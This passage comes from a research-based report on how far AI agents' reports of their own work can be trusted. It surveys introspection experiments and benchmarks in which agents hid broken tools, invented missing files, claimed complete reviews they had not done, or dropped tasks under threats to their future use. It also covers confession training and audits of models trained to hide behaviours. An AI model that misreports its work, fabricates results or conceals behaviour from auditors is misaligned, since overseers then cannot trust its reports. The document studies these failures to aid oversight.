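Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether such detection is introspection. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported these prompts as injections. When the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered "neither". Singh and colleagues think the models may just be reacting to anything irregular. They argue that these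 tests can't establish introspection, but don't claim that models lack it.

Researchers found a similar problem in tests where a model predicts labels derived from its own activations. A simple classifier given only the input words did as well as the model, so the task didn't require the model to use information about its own activations.

There is also evidence that models have more access to their internal states than their answers reveal. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the probabilities that models assigned to possible answers shifted in response to an injection even when their answers denied it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports an intervention. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which light additional training raised detection to as much as 95.5%, with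 no false alarms. But the training was for one narrow task, so the result doesn't show that the model could also report that it had guessed a revenue figure.

Yes-or-no questions are a weakness of many of these tests because an injection can push a model towards "yes", as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) avoided such questions in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They altered a model's activations at one of nine numbered sentences and asked the model which one. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to find the altered sentence. They used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers published copies of the model from many stages of its training.

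Early in training, the probe found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model found it 11.1% of the time, no better than guessing. In the finished base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. So a network can contain information that the model's answers don't reflect, which is one reason to use tools that read activations directly. The model's accuracy fell to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues made the change at layer 6 instead of layer 0. They warn that success on this task doesn't show broader access, since even a simple probe can do it.

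### Does a model know itself better than others do?

Other experiments test whether a model can predict its own behaviour, without changing its activations. In the standard test, two models learn from the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model then predicts its own behaviour better than the second does, it presumably has some information that the second lacks. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Binder and colleagues found such an advantage, while Song and colleagues found none when models judged their own knowledge of language. The survey describes the overall evidence as mixed.

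The newer results are mixed too. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran the standard test on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that each was as good at predicting the other as the other was at predicting itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Some of that advantage may come from models seeing their own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in writing before they answer.

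*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports the broadest test. The researchers measured how models behaved in nine evaluations of behaviors such as breaking policies, lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They then asked each model how often it would do these things in various situations. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which they ran both with and without reasoning.

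| What Blandfort and Pawar used to predict a model's behaviour | Correlation with actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, after it saw the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, after it saw the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after they saw the same questions | 0.35 |
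| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

A correlation of 0 means the predictions tracked nothing, and 1 means a perfect match. The models' answers about themselves were close to useless without the test questions, and even with the questions they were no better than answers about AI agents in general. Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller models at predicting their own behaviour. Asking about "you" also made the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviour, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

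These were questions about what a model would do. A coordinator more often asks what an agent has done, which should be easier to answer because the agent can look back at its context. But to learn whether an agent would report an unreadable file, the coordinator would do better to give it one than to ask.

Together, the experiments make it plausible that models have some access to their own activations. But this access is narrow and unreliable, and nobody has shown that it extends to what a coordinator wants to know.

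### How much one reply changes the odds

To decide how much weight to give a reply of "done", a coordinator needs to know how often agents that failed give that reply and how often agents that succeeded do. It doesn't need to know whether agents can introspect for this.

Suppose that 10% of agents have failed, that 62.5% of failed agents still report success (the next section explains where this figure comes from), and that every sound agent reports success. Among 80 agents, the replies would be:

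| | Replies "done" | Replies "failed" |
|---|---|---|
| 72 sound agents | 72 | 0 |
| 8 failed agents | 5 | 3 |

A reply of "done" is weak evidence of success. Five of the 77 agents that give it have failed, so it lowers the chance of failure only from 10% to about 6.5%. An admission of failure is strong evidence, since all three agents that make one have failed.

If a share f of agents has failed, and a share m of the failed agents and a share s of the others say "done", the chance that an agent that says "done" has failed is fm / (fm + (1 − f)s). For example, 10% of agents might have failed (f = 10%) and all the others might say "done" (s = 100%). If one in ten of the failed agents also said "done", that answer would lower the chance that an agent had failed from 10% to 1.1%. If all the failed agents said it, the chance would stay at 10%, so asking would be no use.

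Admissions are slightly less conclusive in practice, because a sound agent may report a failure by mistake. If one sound agent in 100 did so, about 81% of admissions would be correct, which is still more than enough reason to check the work.

"Done" is even less reassuring when it has to hold for a whole team. Suppose each of the ten agents in the filings example has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are unrelated. Before the coordinator asks them, the chance that at least one has failed is 65%. If all ten reply "done", that chance only falls to 49%. But if agent 7 replies that its pages are blank, the coordinator can stop that batch at once and check the file reader.

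## How well agents' reports match what they did

Researchers measure how often agents say "done" after failing a task by recording each agent's actions and comparing them with its final report. Some break a tool first to see whether the agent mentions the fault. Others give agents ordinary work and look for claims that the record doesn't support.

### Agents with broken tools

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) put agents in a situation very like agent 7's. They assembled 200 simple tasks, such as answering a question from an attached file, and then disabled a tool or left out something the agent needed. Nothing in the instructions encouraged the agents to lie.

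They call the behaviour they were looking for upward deception, after the way employees hide bad news from their superiors. They define it with a function Φ, which judges whether a goal g was achieved and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Φ can judge from the agent's final report, R, or from the full record of the run, τ. Upward deception occurs when

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Both sides can only be 0 or 1, so this holds only when the report implies success and the record shows failure. The definition does not depend on what the agent knew or whether it meant to mislead anyone.

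Guo and colleagues ran 11 models on five types of task and used GPT-5 to judge whether each agent had disclosed the problem. The judging was lenient, since an agent that guessed or invented a file still counted as honest if it said so or left a hint in the file.

| What was wrong | What the agents did | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| The file reader didn't work | Answered without reporting it | 62.5% |
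| The file lacked the information | Answered without reporting it | 76.4% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one lay beside it | Used the other file without saying so | 53.6% |
| There was no download tool | Didn't report the failed download | 72.1% |
| | Invented the file | 22.3% |
| The document didn't exist online | Didn't report the failed download | 60.7% |
| | Invented the file | 45.0% |

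The 62.5% used earlier for failed agents that still report success comes from the first row. It is an average, and the models varied widely around it. GPT-4.1 did not report the broken reader in 27.5% of tasks, and Kimi-k2 did not in 97.5%. In the earlier calculation, a reply of "done" would lower the chance of failure from 10% to about 3% with GPT-4.1's rate, but only to 9.8% with Kimi-k2's.

The invented files are the most worrying result. The agent wrote the missing document, saved it under the requested name, and then analysed it as if it had downloaded it, so a user who looked in the folder would have found the file. GPT-5 was the exception, disclosing the problem every time the document didn't exist, often by labelling a file it had written as synthetic. But in the other four types of task, it hid the problem 42.5% to 75% of the time.

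Many tasks required an answer in a fixed form, such as one option from a list. Guo and colleagues then removed this requirement for three models that had done badly, and the average share of answers that hid the problem fell from 90% to 57.5%. Coordinators like fixed forms because the results are easy to combine, but agent 7 can't mention a blank page in a record that has only two number fields.

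Explicit instructions not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, lowering the average from about 75% to 35%. In the download tasks, removing the follow-up task made agents more likely to report a failed download but didn't reduce the number of invented files.

At the ICML conference in 2026, Guo and colleagues also presented a test of a dedicated tool for reporting failure. With the tool, agents failed to mention the broken file reader 25% of the time, down from 92.5%, and invented nonexistent documents 27.5% of the time, down from 62.5%. The tool helped much less when the file opened but lacked the needed information (90% to 67.5%) or when a similar file was available (52.5% to 45%). It seems to help most when the failure is obvious.

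### Are newer models more candid?

The 11 models are all at least a year old. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, eight of them from 2026, on everyday jobs in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox. Each of the 477 tasks puts the agent under pressure, such as an order from an apparent authority, a threat to the agent's future use, a corrupted file or a limit on searches. A language model compared the agent's report with what the agent had seen and done by that point. It counted reports that materially misled the user, whatever the agent intended, but not honest failures.

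| Model | Released | Runs judged deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 24.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 16.5% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | September 2026 | 14.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 2.2% |
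| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1.7% |

These rates aren't directly comparable with Guo and colleagues', because the tasks are different and the agents could complete many of them. The table does show signs of progress. Opus 5 had no misleading reports in 472 runs, and Astra had seven in 405, not counting another 72 on which the judge reached no clear verdict. Each did far better than an earlier model from its own company. Newer models aren't always better, though, since Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 FlashX came out in the same month as Astra and did worse.

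One case involving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash closely resembles agent 7's. The agent was supposed to attach a resignation letter, but the file was empty, so it wrote replacement text, attached the new file and didn't mention the substitution in its report. In another task, two agents had to forward an email with a return label they couldn't read. One reported that it couldn't read the label, while the other wrote its own "return label", sent it under the original filename and reported success. The second agent got the higher score for completing the task.

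Opus 5 did much worse in a test where nothing was broken. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this generous standard, agents left files unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%).

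In 409 of the 774 incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review. It didn't mention the gap in another 213, and admitted it in only 152. If a coordinator had accepted every review that didn't admit a gap, 63% of the accepted reviews would have been incomplete. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed defects planted in the files at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

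Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of 100 runs. Only Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in both tests. They ranked in that order in each, from most to least candid, but their levels of candor differed greatly between the tests. This may be because recent models have learned to report failures that interrupt their work, such as an error message or a missing attachment, whereas an unread file doesn't interrupt it. The tests differ in too many ways to tell whether this is the reason.

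Adding subagents doesn't solve the problem. In 1,200 further runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegation. Agents that had to delegate covered more files, but when their reviews were incomplete, a large majority of the reports were still misleading. Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic acknowledging that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

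### Everyday work, plans and progress

Agents also make false claims outside tests. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). That is a share of all reports, including those on successful work, whereas the 62.5% for the broken file reader is a share of failed tasks. It also counts reports whose claims may be true but go further than the record supports.

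Yang and colleagues separately examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. For example, one agent added code to create missing database tables and said that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every command it was supposed to run. On average, dealing with a claim like this took 4.3 more messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time.

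They also cite an analysis of developer sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the problems. This is some evidence that agents are not generally becoming more candid, though the share could also have grown because other problems became rarer.

A plan is a self-report about work an agent hasn't done yet. SPADE-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, compares the plan an agent declares with the tool calls it then makes. According to Smyth and colleagues, the benchmark uses added pressure and simulated tools. A gap between plan and action is weaker evidence of trouble than a false report on finished work, since an agent may have a good reason to change its plan once it has seen the files. A coordinator who approved the plan should still hear about the change.

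Agents often don't send progress reports at all. In one set-up in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), software stopped a session whenever the agent left out a required progress marker. Missing markers ended 22.7% of runs, while premature claims of completion ended only 1.6%. A coordinator who treats a missing report as failure would stop a lot of work that might have succeeded. The paper recommends using such reports for diagnosis, but not as the only authority on an agent's state when the software can work that out from its own events.

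### Do agents know their own habits?

Before a job starts, a coordinator might ask an agent how it usually works. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared such answers with how the agents behaved. They ran 18 models three times on each of 86 everyday tasks, producing 4,644 recorded runs. A language model classified each run on 23 aspects of behaviour, such as when the agent asks the user questions and how it responds to a correction.

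They then asked 14 of the models to choose the option that best described their usual behaviour on each aspect. A model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the aspects, compared with 33.3% for random choices. The same answers matched other models' behaviour almost as often, at 48.7% on average. This agrees with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models predict their own behaviour poorly.

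A few models did better. Opus 5's answers matched its own behaviour on 56.5% of the aspects and other models' behaviour on 31.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers matched other models' behaviour more often (46.2%) than its own (34.8%).

The answers about mistakes matter most for oversight. In 96.4% of answers, models said that when a user points out a problem, they name their own mistake and correct it, but they did so in 22.9% of observed cases. Models also sometimes described their behavior as worse than it was. In 67.9% of answers, they said they apply a user's requirements inconsistently, which they did in only 27.4% of cases.

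### Lost results and misread pages

Some false reports are honest mistakes. When a session grows too long for a model's context, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, and the model continues from that. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a false summary in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A script was sending a series of queries and displaying the results on screen. The system stopped it for taking too long, before it had saved the results, but the summary listed the first two queries as completed, with specific results.

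A later session, running on a different model, repeated the summary from its context as fact. A separate chatbot and, at first, the user also believed it. But the output file contained no successful queries. The only sign that something had gone wrong was an exit code, a number that shows how a program ended, and the summary left it out.

This is good evidence that such a failure can happen but poor evidence of how often it does, because it comes from one person's work on one set-up, with three similar incidents in the same two days. The account also doesn't explain why the output file held 11 failed queries when the script had supposedly stopped before saving its results. The word "fabricate" in the paper's subtitle is too strong, because the results had in fact appeared on the screen.

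A developer working alone found another kind of innocent error by running browser agents 160 times on four small tasks, using two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b. After each run, a program checked the web page against a condition that the agents never saw. The agents succeeded in 64 runs, ran out of steps in five, and reported success on work they hadn't done in the other 91. They never reported a failure, so in these runs the developer couldn't tell from a claim of success whether the agent had succeeded.

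The result depended heavily on the task. Both models passed a login task every time, but they falsely claimed success in 38 of 40 runs of a counting task. It also depended on the type of failure. In another condition, the developer ended the login session halfway through, which brought back the login page, and Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs.

The strangest failures came from a third model, Llama-3.3-70B. It logged in to a website, correctly noted that a "Logout" link meant the login had worked, and clicked the link. It then reported, "Login link is present, indicating a successful login." It failed in 34 of 89 runs. Nobody else has repeated the experiment, and the company that hosted the Llama model has since withdrawn it. The developer also found five measurement errors in the test software during the experiment. With only 20 runs per model on each task, small differences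 in the main test mean little.

### Sorting the causes

When an agent reports success after a failure, the report doesn't show why. There are at least four possible explanations, and each could apply to agent 7.

| Cause | What would have happened with agent 7 | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost context | A summary kept the finished records and dropped the blank pages | Check whether the blank pages were still in its context when it wrote the report |
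| Guessing | It filled in figures without registering that the pages were blank | Search its reasoning and intermediate steps for signs that it had noticed |
| A pull towards looking successful | It registered the blank pages but wrote the usual report on a finished batch | Give it an easy way to report failure and see whether it does |
| Deliberate concealment | It hid the blank pages so that the coordinator would accept the batch | Compare runs with and without a reason to hide them |

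Lost context is the easiest explanation to rule out. Smyth and colleagues checked that their files fit in every model's context, so a lack of room doesn't explain why agents left files unread. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) addresses this more directly with 100 tasks in which the failed step and the missing evidence are explicit, so an agent that claims success has been told about the failure.

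To separate guessing from the other causes, researchers need to see what the agent did between the failure and the report. Guo and colleagues' logs help with this. In one run, the agent's search for a drug dose returned "Dose found: None", so it had evidence that the search had failed, but it then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Guo and colleagues picked ten runs as illustrations, so the runs don't show how common this is.

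The effects of wording point to a pull towards looking successful. An agent determined to hide a failure would have little use for a tool that reports one, and an agent that hadn't noticed the failure couldn't use it. Yet the tool reduced silence about the broken reader by more than two thirds. Guo and colleagues suggest that training favours answers that look helpful and complete, and that agents treat error messages as minor glitches. (A tool for reporting failure might also prompt an agent to look for one, so the inference isn't watertight.)

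Deliberate concealment is the hardest to establish. The best evidence would be an agent that reports honestly until it has a reason not to. AgentDecept includes a version of each task without pressure for this comparison, but its headline rates cover only the versions with pressure. In one suggestive case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was adding and removing songs when a notice threatened its future use. It stopped removing songs, marked the task complete and reported only the additions.

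Zhang and colleagues also reran 24 tasks from the same benchmark, delaying the notice from an authority until late in the run. Gemini 3.8 Flash still gave six misleading reports. In four of those runs the notice had never arrived, so it did not cause those reports.

Because the causes are so hard to separate, some researchers object to the word "deception". *MCAIR* (2026) studies nearly the same gap between report and record as Guo and colleagues, but calls it unfaithfulness and doesn't treat it as evidence of intent. *DecepEval* (2026) reserves "deception" for misleading statements or actions that serve an agent's goal. Guo and colleagues' formula would count the Llama model that logged itself out as a deceiver, which seems wrong. They accept that the behaviour can arise without any aim to deceive, but reply that many of their agents had recognised the failure before covering it up. That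 defence works well for an agent that saves an invented document under the requested filename, but less well for one that had to choose one option from a list.

The cause affects what a coordinator should do next. If agent 7's context had lost the blank pages, asking it again would produce the same false answer, and the coordinator would have to restore the file reader's output first. If the agent had the blank pages in its context but nowhere to mention them, an extra field in the record might be enough. If it was hiding them, the coordinator couldn't rely on either change and would have to open the filings.

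## Asking in ways that get more truthful answers

Asking agent 7 again would probably get the same answer. But developers can train a model to be more forthcoming about its failures, and a coordinator can ask questions that are harder to answer falsely.

### Confessions

OpenAI has trained a model to write a separate report on its own conduct, which it calls a confession. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method, which it tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

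1. The model answers a request as usual.
2. A system message asks it for a confession about that answer.
3. The model lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, states whether it met each one, and adds any uncertainties or hard judgement calls.
4. During training, a second model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score has no effect on the reward for the original answer.

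A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating, and can get more by admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where people can turn themselves in and still keep the money.

The scorer can make mistakes, so a model might learn to lie to it. Barak and colleagues expect the model to confess honestly instead, because that is easier. In their example, a model faces a hard programming task with a 10% chance of solving it properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more reward on average. A lie in its confession might also work half the time. But the model can simply show how it fooled the tests, and the scorer can check that specific admission much more easily than it can search a whole program for faults. As long as the scorer accepts an honest confession more than half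 the time, confessing honestly earns more reward than lying.

One experiment used a scorer that was bad at counting words. The model had to write letters with a set number of words in each sentence, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. During training, the scorer got worse at spotting wrong word counts in the letters. The same scorer also graded the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

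### Two figures that are easy to confuse

OpenAI's headline figure of 4.4% is the chance that the model misbehaved and didn't confess, averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. It is calculated over all answers, including those in which the model behaved well, so it is not the miss rate. When the model did misbehave, it confessed about 74% of the time on average and didn't confess the other 26%.

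Suppose a model misbehaves in 170 of 1,000 answers and confesses to 126 of them. The 44 it doesn't confess to are 4.4% of all answers but 26% of the bad ones. A model that misbehaved in 44 answers and never confessed would also score 4.4% on the first measure.

The coordinator needs the 26% figure to judge how much a clean report means. If 10% of agents have failed and 26% of those deny it, a clean report lowers the chance of failure to about 2.8%, compared with 6.5% in the earlier calculation for agents with a broken file reader. The two denial rates come from very different tests, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of what confessions could add.

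False confessions are a problem too. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that, across five tests of whether the model made up facts, it made something up without confessing in 2.9% of answers and confessed falsely in 11%, which is about a fifth of the answers in which it had made nothing up. If one agent in ten had failed and confessions had these error rates, about two thirds of the confessions would come from agents whose work was sound. It is therefore better to check a batch after a confession than to throw it away.

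### Does the training make models more honest?

It's not clear that training GPT-5 Thinking to confess made it more honest, because there may have been little dishonesty to remove. The model already confessed fairly well before the training. The tests gave it reasons to misbehave in its answer, but no particular reason to lie about that afterwards. OpenAI traced almost all the missed confessions to ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed, and a check of the model before training found no deliberate omissions either.

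The training may instead have made the model more thorough. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. The biggest change was that the model more often named its bad behaviour as a failure to meet a specific goal, instead of saying it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred. The word-count experiment is better evidence of honesty because the model was in fact fooling its scorer, but that experiment had no comparison run without confession training.

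A thorough report is still useful to a coordinator. If agent 7 had noticed the blank pages, having to go through its instructions one by one would make it harder to leave them out of the report. But it couldn't report the problem if it had filled in the figures without noticing that the pages were blank.

Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model's confession may also answer every question honestly but reveal nothing about what nobody thought to ask. Developers could undermine the method by punishing models for what they confess. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that this would favour models that hide their bad behaviour as well as models that behave well.

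### Learning to admit mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried a simpler kind of training. They wrote two short conversations for each of 385 school-level questions. In one, the model gives the right answer and, when asked whether its answer was true, says yes. In the other, it gives a wrong answer and then admits it. They trained GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations and called the method self-report fine-tuning.

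The researchers then gave the model longer jobs with a secret second goal. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors but use only American Airlines, even though other airlines were much cheaper. They told it to keep this goal confidential. Afterwards, they asked it to choose between two statements, one of which was "I have hidden goals beyond helping the user."

The untrained model never admitted to a hidden goal, while the trained model almost always did and made false admissions at most 1% of the time. The trained model's F1 score, which combines the share of hidden goals found with the share of admissions that were correct, was 0.98 out of 1. Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the goals' details, depending on the task.

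That is a remarkable result for such simple training, but the secret goal was in the model's instructions, so a coordinator who wrote or could read them wouldn't need to ask. The model also reported what it had been told to do whether or not it had done it, and a coordinator usually wants to know what the agent did.

The deliberate wrong answers in the training also seem to matter. GPT-4.1 already told the truth when asked about its previous answer, so training it on honest admissions left little to correct. Training only on the admissions, without first teaching the model to give wrong answers, had almost no effect on the later tests. This suggests that honesty training works only in situations where the model would otherwise have lied, and developers can't easily list all of those in advance.

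Researchers have also tried to keep honesty separate from the rest of the model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest persona in an add-on that stays switched off while the model works, so training the persona can't change how the model does its job. Researchers at Anthropic tried reserving a marked section of the reply for honest statements, but this did no better than making the model more honest in general and then asking it.

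Whatever the method, a coordinator can't assume that a new version of a model is as candid as the last one. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, using the same procedure each time and rewarding only correct solutions. The finished models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures. Tiny rounding differences in the computation alone could move the share admitted from 19% to 85%.

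Feng and colleagues think this happens because training neither rewarded nor penalized admitting failure. They found a similar spread in the models' use of a polite phrase when no rule covered it. When they added an explicit rule, 19 of 20 models followed it perfectly at the end of training. Their main experiments used models far smaller than those in commercial agents, although eight runs with a larger model also varied widely. A team that upgrades its agents should therefore repeat its honesty tests, even if the new version scores the same on the work itself.

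### What an interview can uncover

An interviewer can learn a lot even from a model that never confesses. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations about AI safety. They then trained the models not to admit their behaviour. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses at its behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

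| What the investigator could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that had the model continue many unfinished texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that had the model write many messages as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that began many of the model's replies for it | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a change to the model's activations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

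The three helpers did better than every tool that read or altered the model's internal activity. One group of models praised everything Anthropic researchers showed them but treated other people normally, and none of those internal tools helped to find this. When the investigator had the models write messages as the user, they wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed up that clue and found the behaviour in 29 of 32 audits of two such models.

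This is the best evidence in favour of talking to models, which needs no access to their internals. But the investigator succeeded mostly by giving the models varied things to do and studying the replies. Without a helper to write many different prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Pushing for admissions is also risky. The altered models in the last row of the table often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false admissions.

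Tools that read internals helped with some models. With ordinary chat, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits. A tool that describes activations in words raised this to 14, and two of the helpers raised it to 15.

Interviews also have limits. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that conversation alone worked best on models that mentioned their bias in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. Sheshadri and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with human investigators. In one, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. In the other, talking to the models wasn't enough to identify those that underperformed on purpose.

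Training can make the interviewer's job easier. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model describe habits it has picked up in training. With the add-on, the AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time. The paper reports 53% for the next-best tool, but AuditBench now lists its own best tool at 58.0%, which would leave the add-on almost no lead. Another model had learned dozens of tricks for pleasing its graders. It admitted to 16 of 52 with the add-on and two without, but never stated their shared aim of getting a high score.

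These audits test for habits that a model shows in every job. The fault in agent 7's file reader is specific to one job, so interviewing the model beforehand would not have predicted it. Giving the model an unreadable file, as suggested earlier, would at least show how it reacts to one.

### How the wording changes the answer

Small changes in how you ask a question can have large effects. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, asked 14 of the AuditBench models the same 50 questions under three sets of instructions that encouraged disclosure to different degrees. On average, the models admitted their hidden behaviour 4%, 7% and 22% of the time.

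Pressure can also produce false answers. When Prasanna and colleagues pressed an ordinary model to name its goal, it sometimes made one up, such as keeping users engaged. In 9% of its answers it seemed to admit to fostering emotional bonds with users, although nobody had trained it to do so. A coordinator testing an interview technique should therefore try it on agents with nothing to confess.

Wording also matters. Li and colleagues found that their trained model admitted to hidden goals more readily than to causing harm. This was partly because some of the goals weren't obviously harmful, but the researchers also suspect that models avoid calling themselves harmful. They got the most detail by first asking a question with only two possible answers, then asking open-ended ones.

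Sometimes the best question doesn't mention the subject. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a model to assume that its user was a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. The model denied knowing when asked directly, but it used the feminine form of "pleased" when the user asked it to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French. A coordinator can similarly ask an agent for something it could produce only if it had done the work.

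### Questions for agent 7

"Is everything all right?" is a weak question because "yes" is a plausible answer whatever happened. It is better to ask for something specific that the coordinator can check against a filing or the log.

| Weak question | What is wrong with it | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Is everything all right? | Agent 7 can say yes without looking at its work | On which page and line did you find each revenue figure? |
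| Did the file reader work? | It returned no errors, so "yes" seems true | What text did it return for your last three filings? |
| Are your figures accurate? | It invites the agent to repeat its covering note | Which figures did you copy, and which did you estimate? |
| Did you follow your instructions? | The agent used the right tools and format | List each instruction. What evidence do you have that you met it? |
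| Why did you make up these figures? | It may draw a false confession from a sound agent | What did you do when a filing gave no clear figure? |

Agent 7 could still make up an answer to any of the stronger questions, including a page and line, but the coordinator could quickly check it. The question about the returned text is even better, because the true answer is "none" and the coordinator can confirm that in the log.

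Experiments support some of these habits more than others. The file-reader experiments showed that agents hide fewer failures when they are told not to guess and when they have a tool for reporting failure. The results on wording and question order also come from experiments, though those were about finding hidden goals and traits, not failed work. The main reason given here for asking for page and line numbers is an argument, not an experimental result: a specific claim is easy to check. Knowing that it will have to give a page number might also make an agent read more carefully, but that is a guess.

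Questioning two agents separately is also a reasonable idea, though this report has no experiment that tests it. Suppose agent 3 receives agent 7's figures and converts them to dollars. The coordinator could ask each of them, without showing either the other's reply, what currency and units the figures were in when agent 7 handed them over. If one says thousands of euros and the other says millions, at least one is wrong, and the coordinator has learned this without opening a filing. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two agents running on the same model may make the same plausible guess, and agent 3 may only know what agent 7 told it. The questions work best when they are about a detail that neither agent could guess.

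### What dialogue can add to the records

Some things a coordinator needs to know never appear in a log. A log may show that an agent entered 4,200 as a company's revenue, but not that the filing gave two revenue figures, that the agent chose the one without a discontinued business, or that it wasn't sure which one the user wanted. OpenAI's confessions include a list of such uncertainties and judgement calls, and any coordinator can ask for one without special training.

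The best time to ask about assumptions is before the work starts. The coordinator could ask all ten agents what they will do if a filing is in euros, covers 15 months or can't be opened. If four plan to report thousands and six plan to report millions, the coordinator has found the mix-up over units before any agent has read a filing. Models predict their own behaviour poorly, so the coordinator shouldn't treat the answers as forecasts. But the answers still show where the instructions are unclear, and the coordinator can then clarify them in writing.

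An agent's intentions are harder to establish after the fact than its actions. In one OpenAI test, a model had a reason to answer questions badly, because its developers would not release it if it scored above 50%. Most of the confessions that seemed to fail on this test were borderline cases in which the model admitted to wrong answers but didn't give that reason. An agent's explanation of why it did something may be worth hearing, but the coordinator has much less evidence to check it against than for a claim about what the agent did.

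Asking about uncertainty is more practical. Each agent could name the five records it trusts least and say why, and the coordinator could open those filings first. The coordinator should also open a few others, since an agent that doesn't know its file reader is broken may pick five at random.

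## Recording what agents do and what they tell each other

When an agent names the records it trusts least, the coordinator knows where to look first but still has to find out what happened there. The action record is usually the quickest way to do that, because the software around the agent writes it as the agent works. How much it helps depends on what that software stores.

### What to record

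A usable record holds every tool call together with its result, and every message between agents. Each entry also needs the agent's identity, the time, and a link to whatever the agent produced from it. For one filing in agent 7's batch, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What the coordinator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent 7, first run, with model version | Count problems by agent |
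| Time | 14:02:09 | Put events in order |
| Tool call | File reader, filing 612 | See which filing the agent tried to open |
| Result | No error, 0 characters of text | See that the reader returned nothing |
| Message | To coordinator: "Batch complete, 100 of 100" | Compare the claim with the results before it |
| Link | This call led to row 612 of the table | Trace a wrong figure back to its source |

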